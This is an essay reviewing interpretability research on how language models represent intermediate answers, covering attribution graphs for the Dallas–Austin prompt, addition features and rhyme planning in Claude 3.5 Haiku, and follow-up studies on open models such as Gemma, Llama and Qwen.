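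A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several layers, shortens the paths a reader has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced it to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read but may be less faithful to the model. In the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph leaves this out, so it is inaccurate if the model itself works that way.

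The imitation is far from perfect. Of the 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 235 are active on an average token. The normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also took a smaller, 18-layer model and ran it with a transcoder in place of its MLP blocks. The most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of a varied set of prompts. (They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident.)

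### From features to a graph

The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, so to explain a particular answer, the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they measure the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version and add it back as an "error node". They also fix each attention head's pattern (how much it takes from each earlier token) and the factors that normalise the residual stream at their values from the original run.

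The corrected model matches the original's activations and output exactly only because the error nodes correct any differences. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. An exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the two models work the same way.

The corrections also make the arithmetic simple. With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is proportional to the first feature's activation. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

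$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(W^{\ell_s\to\ell}_{\text{dec},s}\big)^{\!\top}J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W^{\ell_t}_{\text{enc},t}.$$

The decoder vector is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and the encoder vector is the direction that $t$ responds to. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry a vector from the source's layer and token to the target's. The weight $w$ measures how much of what $s$ writes reaches $t$ in the encoder direction. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

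A toy graph for the Dallas prompt shows how this works. It has only five nodes, and all the numbers are invented.

| Source | Target | Source activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "capital" | "say a capital" | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| "Texas" | "say Austin" | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "say a capital" | "say Austin" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Dallas" | "say Austin" | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

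The input to "say Austin" is 4.0, of which "Texas" supplies 2.4 (60 per cent), "say a capital" 1.0 (25 per cent) and the direct edge from "Dallas" 0.6 (15 per cent). Suppose the feature's threshold is 3.2. Removing the direct edge lowers the input to 3.4 and leaves the feature on, but removing "say a capital" lowers it to 3.0 and turns the feature off. The size of an edge measures its contribution on this prompt, but the effect of removing it also depends on the threshold and the other inputs.

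A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges and divide each one by the total flowing into its target, which gives a matrix $\tilde A$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total influence of each node on each other node is the sum over paths of every length:

$$B=\tilde A+\tilde A^2+\tilde A^3+\cdots=(I-\tilde A)^{-1}-I .$$

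In the toy graph, "Dallas" influences "say Austin" directly with a strength of 0.15 and through "Texas" with a strength of 1 × 0.6, for a total of 0.75. The total influence of "capital" on "say Austin" is 0.25. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings, about a tenth of the nodes remain, and the pruned graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

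Hundreds of nodes may still remain, and a person then groups those with similar roles into "supernodes". In one prompt that asks for an acronym, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the three form one supernode. Such grouping is hard to avoid because the transcoder divides concepts so finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. "Texas" in the real Dallas graph is also a group of features that researchers chose by judgement.

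### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In that graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" separately activate the "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities as the next word. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "Austin", partly through another group, "say Austin". A shortcut also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does take two steps here, and that the shortcut works alongside them.

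The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers next intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. So the branch that identifies the state and the branch that leads the model to name a capital can fail separately.

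Some of this agreement with the graph may be automatic. To change a feature that writes to many layers, the researchers choose a range of layers and block the change's indirect effects within that range. Direct effects on other features there match the graph by construction. The effect on the model's answer is not guaranteed to match, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as the most important check. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not regroup features afterwards to fit the results.

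For the swap, the researchers first made a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same shape, with "California" replacing "Texas" and "say Sacramento" replacing "say Austin". Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers did not change any feature for saying "Sacramento", so the rest of the model must have computed that answer from the new state.

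### One value and the machinery that uses it

The swap gives some support to the single-feature view. An identifiable group of features carries the intermediate answer, and researchers can predictably change the output by changing only that group. If the model had gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", or had spread the intermediate answer over thousands of features with other functions, replacing one group should not have worked.

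But none of these features is a good candidate for the capability itself, which is naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. "Texas" concerns one state and is useful in many other tasks. "Say a capital" doesn't specify which capital, and "say Austin" gives the same answer whatever the question. "California" led to "Sacramento" only because connections elsewhere in the model link the two and "say a capital" was active. Without "say a capital", the model would presumably have produced something else about California.

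The two-step process is also simpler than the word "reasoning" might suggest. The "Texas" features promote Texan answers, the "say a capital" features promote capitals, and "Austin" gets support from both. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar arrangement for a fact that needs no intermediate step. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path promotes sports and another promotes basketball. Suppressing either path greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other path. The Dallas prompt mainly adds a link from the city to its state.

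Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for places that are not US states. The output still changed to the corresponding capital, but some of these features needed a larger injection. They suggest that such features "fit" less naturally into the circuit that the prompt has activated, which is unsurprising because the prompt is about a state. The strength a feature needs therefore depends on the circuit it enters as well as on the feature itself.

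The swap shows that the model can reach an answer through the state, and that the answer follows the substituted state when researchers intervene this strongly. It does not measure how much the model normally relies on "Texas". The intervention pushes the "Texas" features below zero while activating another state's, and a change that large could overwhelm a shortcut that usually contributes a good deal to the answer.

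### How far to trust the graph

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are success cases. This hardly affects the Dallas result, which is supported by its own interventions, but it makes it much harder to conclude from Dallas that capabilities in general are circuits of nameable features. When a graph makes no sense, the failure alone doesn't show whether the transcoder missed the relevant features or the computation doesn't divide into features that a person could name.

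Sometimes the transcoder is clearly at fault. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware with scrambled capital letters and spelling, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the inputs to the features behind the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so a feature that matters because something has switched it off does not appear.

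A clear path in the graph may not exist in the original model, because the transcoder learned to match the MLP blocks' outputs, not how they compute them. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew quickly over subsequent layers. Long paths are therefore less reliable than short ones. The path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is short, and the experiments tested both of its steps.

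Those experiments are fairly coarse, though. Researchers typically changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. A complete account would predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer.

Each graph is also limited to a single prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, calls the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show the steps from Dallas to Austin, but it does not directly show how a model stores facts about states and capitals in general. Explaining a capability requires tracing many such prompts.

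### Why the model attends to one word and not another

The Dallas graph shows what information attention heads carry between words, but not why they attend to those words. For some tasks, this omission makes such a graph useless. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original method traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model selected that word.

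Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. An attention head scores each earlier token by combining the residual stream at the current position, the query, with the residual stream at the earlier one, the key. If sparse autoencoders describe these as sums of features, $x_q=\sum_i a_i v_i$ and $x_k=\sum_j b_j u_j$, then apart from bias and error terms the score is

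$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_j .$$

Each term is the product of two features' activations, one at each position, so a feature contributes nothing through that term unless its partner is also active. This interaction is stricter than the one in the original graphs, where contributions add up until they reach a threshold. If a head's attention depends on such a pair, it makes little sense to ask which of the two features is responsible.

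In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the earlier "Sally", but only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores. The model then began to suggest common names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they prevented the remaining heads from changing their attention patterns, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

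Multiple-choice questions provide another example. Certain features are active on the option that the model treats as correct, and a small set of attention heads attends to whichever option has them. Suppressing these features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one changed the model's answer. This suggests that "correct answer" features strongly influence the output, but do so by changing which option the heads attend to.

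To assign each edge to particular heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. The effects that pass through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt it came from.

Other groups have since included attention in their analyses of the Dallas example. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features and graphs, displays a version from the OpenMOSS group in which interpretable parts replace the attention layers as well as the MLP blocks. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a nearly identical prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using a graph whose edges are the signals that cause heads to attend.

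### The same question in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can now use the method on several open models with a free library called circuit-tracer. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that in Gemma-2-2B, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" first activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features. It also reports direct paths from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both the two-step route and the shortcut occur in this much weaker model too.

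Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, extended this to 100 prompts about Gemma-2-2B's knowledge of capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Grouping features by hand can take one or two hours per graph, so they had another language model, GPT-5 mini, do it from short descriptions of the features. It produced a group for the right state or country on 97 prompts. Two of the other three graphs contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and the third contained none.

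GPT-5 mini also had the prompt as input, so it could infer which state to look for. It would help to know how often it would also have found a group for a wrong state. The interventions are more convincing, because setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling the group's activation raised it.

Patel and colleagues found both effects on prompts that Gemma-2-2B had answered correctly and on prompts that it had answered wrongly. On the prompts it answered wrongly, the model had the intermediate answer, which had the right kind of influence, but the model still failed. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports something similar in a newer model, Gemma-3-4B, which correctly answered only 25 of 46 questions about US states and 30 of 51 about countries. Most of its errors were intermediate answers, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland"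 for Zurich.

These failures are hard to reconcile with a strict single-feature view. If having the right intermediate feature were enough to answer such questions, the models should have succeeded. They failed because that feature promoted the right capital too weakly compared with everything promoting other answers.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated a case study by Lindsey and colleagues, using ordinary MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features, and found an analogous circuit. This makes it less likely that the two-step path is an artifact of the transcoder.

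*ADAG* (2026) applies an automatic grouping method to the Dallas question in Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the groups concern other states and their capitals and hardly affect the answer. For the group labelled "capital city first token", the results show "Texas" as the model's most likely answer, at 93.4 per cent, while for several other groups it remains "Austin". If these are the probabilities after suppressing each group, as seems likely, then this model too completes only the first step, from Dallas to Texas, when the "capital city" group is suppressed.

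### A state that is readable but not used

Zahedi and colleagues tested the intermediate step without a graph or a dictionary of features, using two "lenses" that translate a vector from the residual stream into words. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the last layer and reads off the next word. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, accounts for what later layers usually do with the vector. For a word $w$ with output vector $u_w$, the J-lens direction at layer $\ell$ is $J_\ell^{\top}u_w$, where $J_\ell$ is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final output.

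In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the J-lens ranked the right state among its top five words at the city's token from about layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from about layer 22. The model therefore seems to represent the state many layers before it is about to output it.

To replace one word with another, they changed the vector $h$ at a single token and layer to

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat d_o)\,\hat d_o+s\,\lvert h\cdot\hat d_o\rvert\,\hat d_n ,$$

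where $\hat d_o$ and $\hat d_n$ are the unit directions of the old and new words and $s$ is the strength. This removes the old word's component and adds $s$ times as much of the new word's. With $s=4$, swapping the state at the city token produced the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs, and swapping the country did so in 98 per cent. Random changes never worked.

Swapping the state or country was about as effective as copying over the entire vector from a prompt about another city. Swapping the city instead, "Dallas" for "Oakland", succeeded in only 65 per cent of the US pairs and 85 per cent of the others. At this one place in the model, a single direction carries nearly all the information about the city that the rest of the computation uses. This is some of the best evidence for the part of the single-feature view that the Dallas experiment did not refute.

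The questions about countries also show why a successful swap does not establish how a model usually finds its answer. In 77 per cent of those questions, the J-lens could read the capital at the last token no later than the country. Zahedi and colleagues take this as a sign of a memorised link from the city to the capital. Yet replacing the country worked most often in these questions. The model may have both a direct route and one through the country, and rely mainly on the direct route until someone makes a strong change to the country.

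From layer 23, the J-lens could also read "Texas" at the last token of the Dallas prompt, where the model produces its answer. The same kind of swap there gave the new capital in at most 8 per cent of US pairs and 22 per cent of the others. From layer 25 onwards, replacing the whole vector at the last token with one from another prompt did change the answer, so by then the last token must have contained something else that determined the capital. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token, and that the readable copy at the last token plays little part.

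The failure could have another cause. Near the top of the model, a J-lens direction increasingly resembles an instruction to say the word, so pushing towards "California" at the last token may just make the model say "California". Both explanations imply that a direction's effect depends on what comes after it.

The J-lens comes from a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, who propose that the representations a model can put into words form a "global workspace", a psychologists' term for information that many mental processes can draw on. In Gemma-3-4B, however, a readable "Texas" was not available to every later step. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento" if they made the swap at the city token and "California" if they made it at the last token.

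## Arithmetic and the reuse of one feature in many circuits

Labeling a "Texas" feature always involves some guesswork, because nobody can list every text in which it ought to be active. Features for addition can be labeled with less guesswork, since there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Lindsey and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them and found features whose function they could state almost exactly. They then found one of these features active in texts that contain no written sum.

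### How the model adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the attribution graph has two main paths. One works with approximate sizes. Features for numbers near 36 and near 59 activate a feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". The other deals only with last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues call features like "6 plus 9" lookup-table features, because each works like one entry in a memorised addition table.

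Neither path gives 95 by itself, but together they do, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart and 95 is the only one within five of 92. This method works as long as the estimate is off by less than five, and the model never has to carry a one.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process.

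Researchers at Anthropic also tested whether the two paths are separate. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the first result may be partly coincidence.

### Reading a feature from a grid of sums

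To work out what each feature does, the researchers drew an "operand plot", a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The shade of each square shows how active the feature is at the equals sign. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers produces stripes parallel to one side. A feature that depends on the total produces diagonal lines, because all the squares on a diagonal have the same sum. The feature for "the sum ends in 5" produces diagonals ten squares apart, covering 1,000 of the 10,000 squares. The lookup feature for "9 plus 9" produces 100 isolated dots in a regular pattern, and a feature for approximate sizes produces a smear.

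Unlike a label drawn from a feature's most active passages, an operand plot covers every case, though only for these sums.

The isolated dots have a mathematical explanation. Suppose a transcoder feature took the two last digits as direct inputs, so that its total before the threshold was $f(a)+g(b)$. To detect sums ending in 5, it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. However,

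$$[f(1)+g(4)]+[f(2)+g(3)]=[f(1)+g(3)]+[f(2)+g(4)].$$

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. A feature of this kind therefore cannot get from two digits to their sum in one step. Even detecting that the sum ends in 5 takes a small circuit with an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide in Claude.

### The same feature in tables and citations

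The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. One example is a table of astronomical measurements where earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicts that it ended at minute 45. Another is a table of business costs, where an entry of $26,880 is followed by one about $9,000 higher.

The feature is also active in academic citations. Given "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", the model continues with "995". *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 36 + 1959 = 1995. In the attribution graph, five features that also appear in simple sums combine with two groups of features, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

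Lindsey and colleagues used the citation case to test whether the feature matters. Before any intervention, the model gave "995" a probability of 98.6 per cent. When they suppressed the "6 plus 9" feature, the most likely continuations were "997" at 54.8 per cent and "993" at 22.2 per cent, so the model still chose the right decade but got the last digit wrong. When they also activated "9 plus 9", the model predicted "998" at 66.6 per cent, with "995" at 18.2 per cent.

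When the researchers replaced one addition-table feature with the one for 9 + 9, the last digit of the model's answer changed from 5 to 8, the last digit of 18. An addition-table feature has little direct effect on the output and acts mainly through the features for sums, so the result depends on the connections between them.

For the astronomical and financial tables, the only evidence is that the feature is active in the right places. The graphs also don't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition and which two numbers to add, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Recognising these things is much of what one would call the ability to date a journal article.

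### A nine that is not the answer

In all these examples the model outputs the sum. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" it has to compute 9, multiply it by 3, and output 27. The "4 + 5" lookup feature promotes "9" as the next token, which would be wrong here, but it also feeds features that take 9 as an input, including a multiplication lookup feature for 3 × 9.

Other features respond to the type of expression, a sum that is about to be multiplied. They help activate both lookup features and a feature that seems to mark 9 as an intermediate result. This last feature slightly suppresses "9" as an output, which could help explain why the model doesn't give it as the answer, but the strongest suppression of "9" in the graph comes from error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph suggestive, and this finding is less certain than the citation result.

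Even so, each lookup feature in these examples performs one specific operation wherever it is active. The "6 plus 9" feature helps produce the answer in a plain sum and a date in a citation. The "4 + 5" feature can supply a final answer or a number for the next step. Which capability a lookup feature serves depends on which features activate it and on what later features do with its output.

This kind of reuse fits the intermediate position, which holds that features are parts and capabilities are arrangements of those parts. Cutting only the connections between features would test the position's other prediction, but none of these experiments did that.

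### Heuristics and dials

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a quite different account of arithmetic, based on individual neurons in four open models, including Llama3-8B. On the prompt "226 - 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Another might respond to an even first number. Each neuron follows a simple rule, or heuristic, and the right answer gets the highest score because many of these rules raise it. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics" and contrasts it with a proper algorithm.

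To test the idea, they sorted the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation by the type of rule each neuron seemed to follow, and could classify 91 per cent of them. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on problems where it did not. On problems that the model got wrong, many rules still applied, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right. Gemma-2-2B's failures on state capitals were similar.

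Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They found that the residual stream for a number $a$ is approximately

$$h(a)=c_0\,a+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}\Big(c_T\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}+s_T\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\Big),$$

where $c_0$, $c_T$ and $s_T$ are fixed vectors. The first term places the number on a line. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a dial that makes one full turn every $T$ numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, which is their name for the whole pattern.

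Adding then means turning the dials. On the ten-step dial, 36 points to 6, and moving on nine steps, for the 9 in 59, passes zero and stops at 5. On the hundred-step dial, 36 moved on by 59 stops at 95. The hundred-step dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the ten-step dial. The hundred-step dial gives the approximate answer and the ten-step dial gives the last digit, much as the two paths in Claude do.

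Kantamneni and Tegmark found where in GPT-J the new dial positions appear, but not how the neurons produce them. They suspect the neurons use trigonometric identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$, but could not isolate the calculation. The evidence for a dial showing the sum was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models they studied.

### Fourteen months and February

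*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) connects the two descriptions by studying how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does not go six steps around a circle from August, even though it represents the months in a circle and small networks trained only on modular addition compute by moving around circles.

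The researchers showed this by patching activity between prompts. When they patched activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they patched activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers with an extra hundred as correct, the model gave the expected number in more than 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. Even when the activity came from questions about months that the model had answered wrongly, the model gave the correct sum after patching 63 per cent of the time. It had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

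An intermediate result of 14 becomes "February" in one context and "14" in another, just as Claude's 9 can be a final answer or an intermediate step. The evidence is better for the 14, because Feucht and colleagues moved the intermediate result from one context to the other and observed how the output changed.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons. With one exception, which they set aside, the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours belong to this group. Each neuron is active at regular intervals as the numbers increase, and neurons with the same interval together write a direction that points to the right place on one dial.

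Some of these neurons, taken individually, look much like heuristics. In questions about hours, one neuron responds when the starting time is a multiple of five and the number of hours added leaves remainder 1 when divided by five. This is an entry in an addition table for remainders, comparable to the "6 plus 9" feature in Claude. Removing just the two neurons that track whether the total is odd or even shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring ones, as expected if short dials make up for the imprecision of long ones.

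### How much each account explains

The studies of open models each report how well a model performs with only the proposed mechanism, or part of it, in place.

| Study | What the researchers kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | The arithmetic circuit, with other parts set to their averages | 96 per cent of the score for the right answer |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Formulas in place of the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons | About 75 per cent of the performance with the real inputs |
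| Feucht and colleagues | Only the 28 addition neurons in layer 18, with all other layers intact | 86 per cent accuracy on sums, against 95 normally |

The highest figure, 96 per cent, is not the most informative, because Nikankin and colleagues obtained it with a circuit that includes most of the model's MLP blocks. They also got good results with only 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers. The 86 per cent figure concerns a single layer, and removing those 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues give no comparable figure for Claude, so the share of its addition that the traced circuit explains is unknown.

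I think these results are compatible with that circuit. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic, and it also marks one position in a repeating cycle of ten. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises earlier work that found a similar split in other models, where low-frequency waves represent approximate size and high-frequency waves represent remainders.

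It is harder to settle whether a model that adds this way has an algorithm. A bag of heuristics suggests separate rules that might fail separately, while a set of dials suggests one procedure for every pair of numbers. Removing a rule mainly reduces accuracy on the problems it applies to, which seems to favour the heuristics, but damaging one part of a dial would have a similar effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least, the procedure seems to consist of neurons that each cover some of the cases.

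The open-model accounts above all concern short problems in which each number is one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma-2-9B, which splits numbers into digits, must need mechanisms beyond those described. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B, using ten components from or near a known circuit. Four of the ten were causally redundant, including two attention heads whose output strongly resembled an answer.

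### A lookup feature as a small capability

A defender of the single-feature view could reply that knowing that 6 plus 9 ends in 5 is a capability, though a tiny one. The "6 plus 9" feature gives the right output for a definite range of inputs and works in several kinds of text, and replacing it has a predictable result. It seems to qualify as a capability by any standard that doesn't depend on size.

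This reply is fair, and it makes the disagreement partly about scale, but it works only for tasks about as small as one entry in a table. There are 55 different pairs of digits, counting 6 and 9 the same as 9 and 6, and even a complete set of lookup features would give only the last digit of the sum. The model would still need to extract the digits, estimate the size of the total and combine the results. Anyone who holds that single features store entries in the addition table, but that addition itself requires a circuit, already accepts most of the circuit view of the abilities people usually ask about.

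Even a capability as small as finding the last digit of 6 plus 9 may not belong to a single unit in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, several neurons jointly compute the sum modulo 10, and none of them gives the last digit alone. A dictionary trained on their layer might combine their work into one "6 plus 9" feature, so whether this counts as one part or several would depend on the dictionary.

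## Planning ahead, compared across models of different size

In the sums and state capitals above, the model only had to get the next word right. A rhyme constrains a word several tokens away, and the words in between have to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and choosing a rhyming word only at the end.

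The attribution graph for "rabbit" leads back to the newline, the token between the two lines of the couplet. There, features for the sound of "it" activate features for words that would complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit", before the model has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promote that word at the end of the line.

The "rabbit" features also influence the words leading up to "rabbit". In a second graph, for the word "like", they activate a group of features that respond just before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used different words to lead up to the other candidate, "habit", and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

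The researchers tested where these features have their effect by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" at one token after another. The probabilities of the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were not active anywhere else, so suppressing them elsewhere could hardly have mattered. The result for "green" is more informative because the researchers could add that feature at any token, yet adding it had an effect only at the newline.

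The "green" feature, which came from another poem, is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, including on misspellings, so it is not specific to planning. It acts as a plan at the newline because later computations use the word it represents there to determine how the line ends.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to "green". It continued a poem about a bot named Claude with "who tried to be helpful and green", although the earlier words in that line don't lead naturally to "green".

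The 70 per cent figure measures what the model does when researchers force a word on it. It is less clear how often the model plans unaided, because they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half, or the model doesn't always plan.

### Forward and backward planning

Studying how such a mechanism develops requires more than one model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) compared five open models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (trained weights). They traced each model's features with transcoders, as in the Dallas example.

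Planning here means meeting two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later, beyond the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why the second condition matters. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and that representation may cause it to produce "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would have produced "is" in any case, so this is not backward planning.

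This definition is stricter than the one in much of the earlier work, where researchers counted a model as planning if they could predict its later words from its current activity. A model reciting 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning.

In a more realistic example, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe (a small classifier trained on internal activity) could often predict from the last token of the prompt which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time. The choice of animal could depend on activity at several tokens, but the information the probe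 used at the last token evidently had little influence on it.

### An accountant in five sizes of model

The main task is much smaller than writing a poem. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it has to anticipate a noun it hasn't written yet. Each prompt begins with one completed example, such as a description of a biologist, to show the form the answer should take.

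All five models produced "a" on more than 80 per cent of the prompts that called for it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an". The two smallest always answered "a", and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between. The dataset has 353 nouns that take "a" and 105 that take "an", so a model could score 77 per cent overall without planning ahead by always choosing "a", which makes the "an" prompts the real test of planning.

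Even the smallest models often produced the intended noun when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, so their difficulty was in choosing the article. The gap between knowing a word and choosing the right word to precede it is clearer in a second task, where a model should continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left" with "Now there is 1". The small models computed the right number whichever verb the researchers gave them, but when they had to choose the verb themselves, they chose the wrong one and produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

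In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accounting activate features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activate features for saying "an". Hanna and Ameisen call the first two groups planning features. As in Claude, these seem to represent the word itself rather than the act of planning it.

The researchers searched for these features automatically across the whole dataset. A feature qualified if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word directly or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. The 14-billion-parameter model had many such features, whether or not it chose the article correctly. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they correctly chose "an" and far fewer when they didn't. The two smallest models had few in either case.

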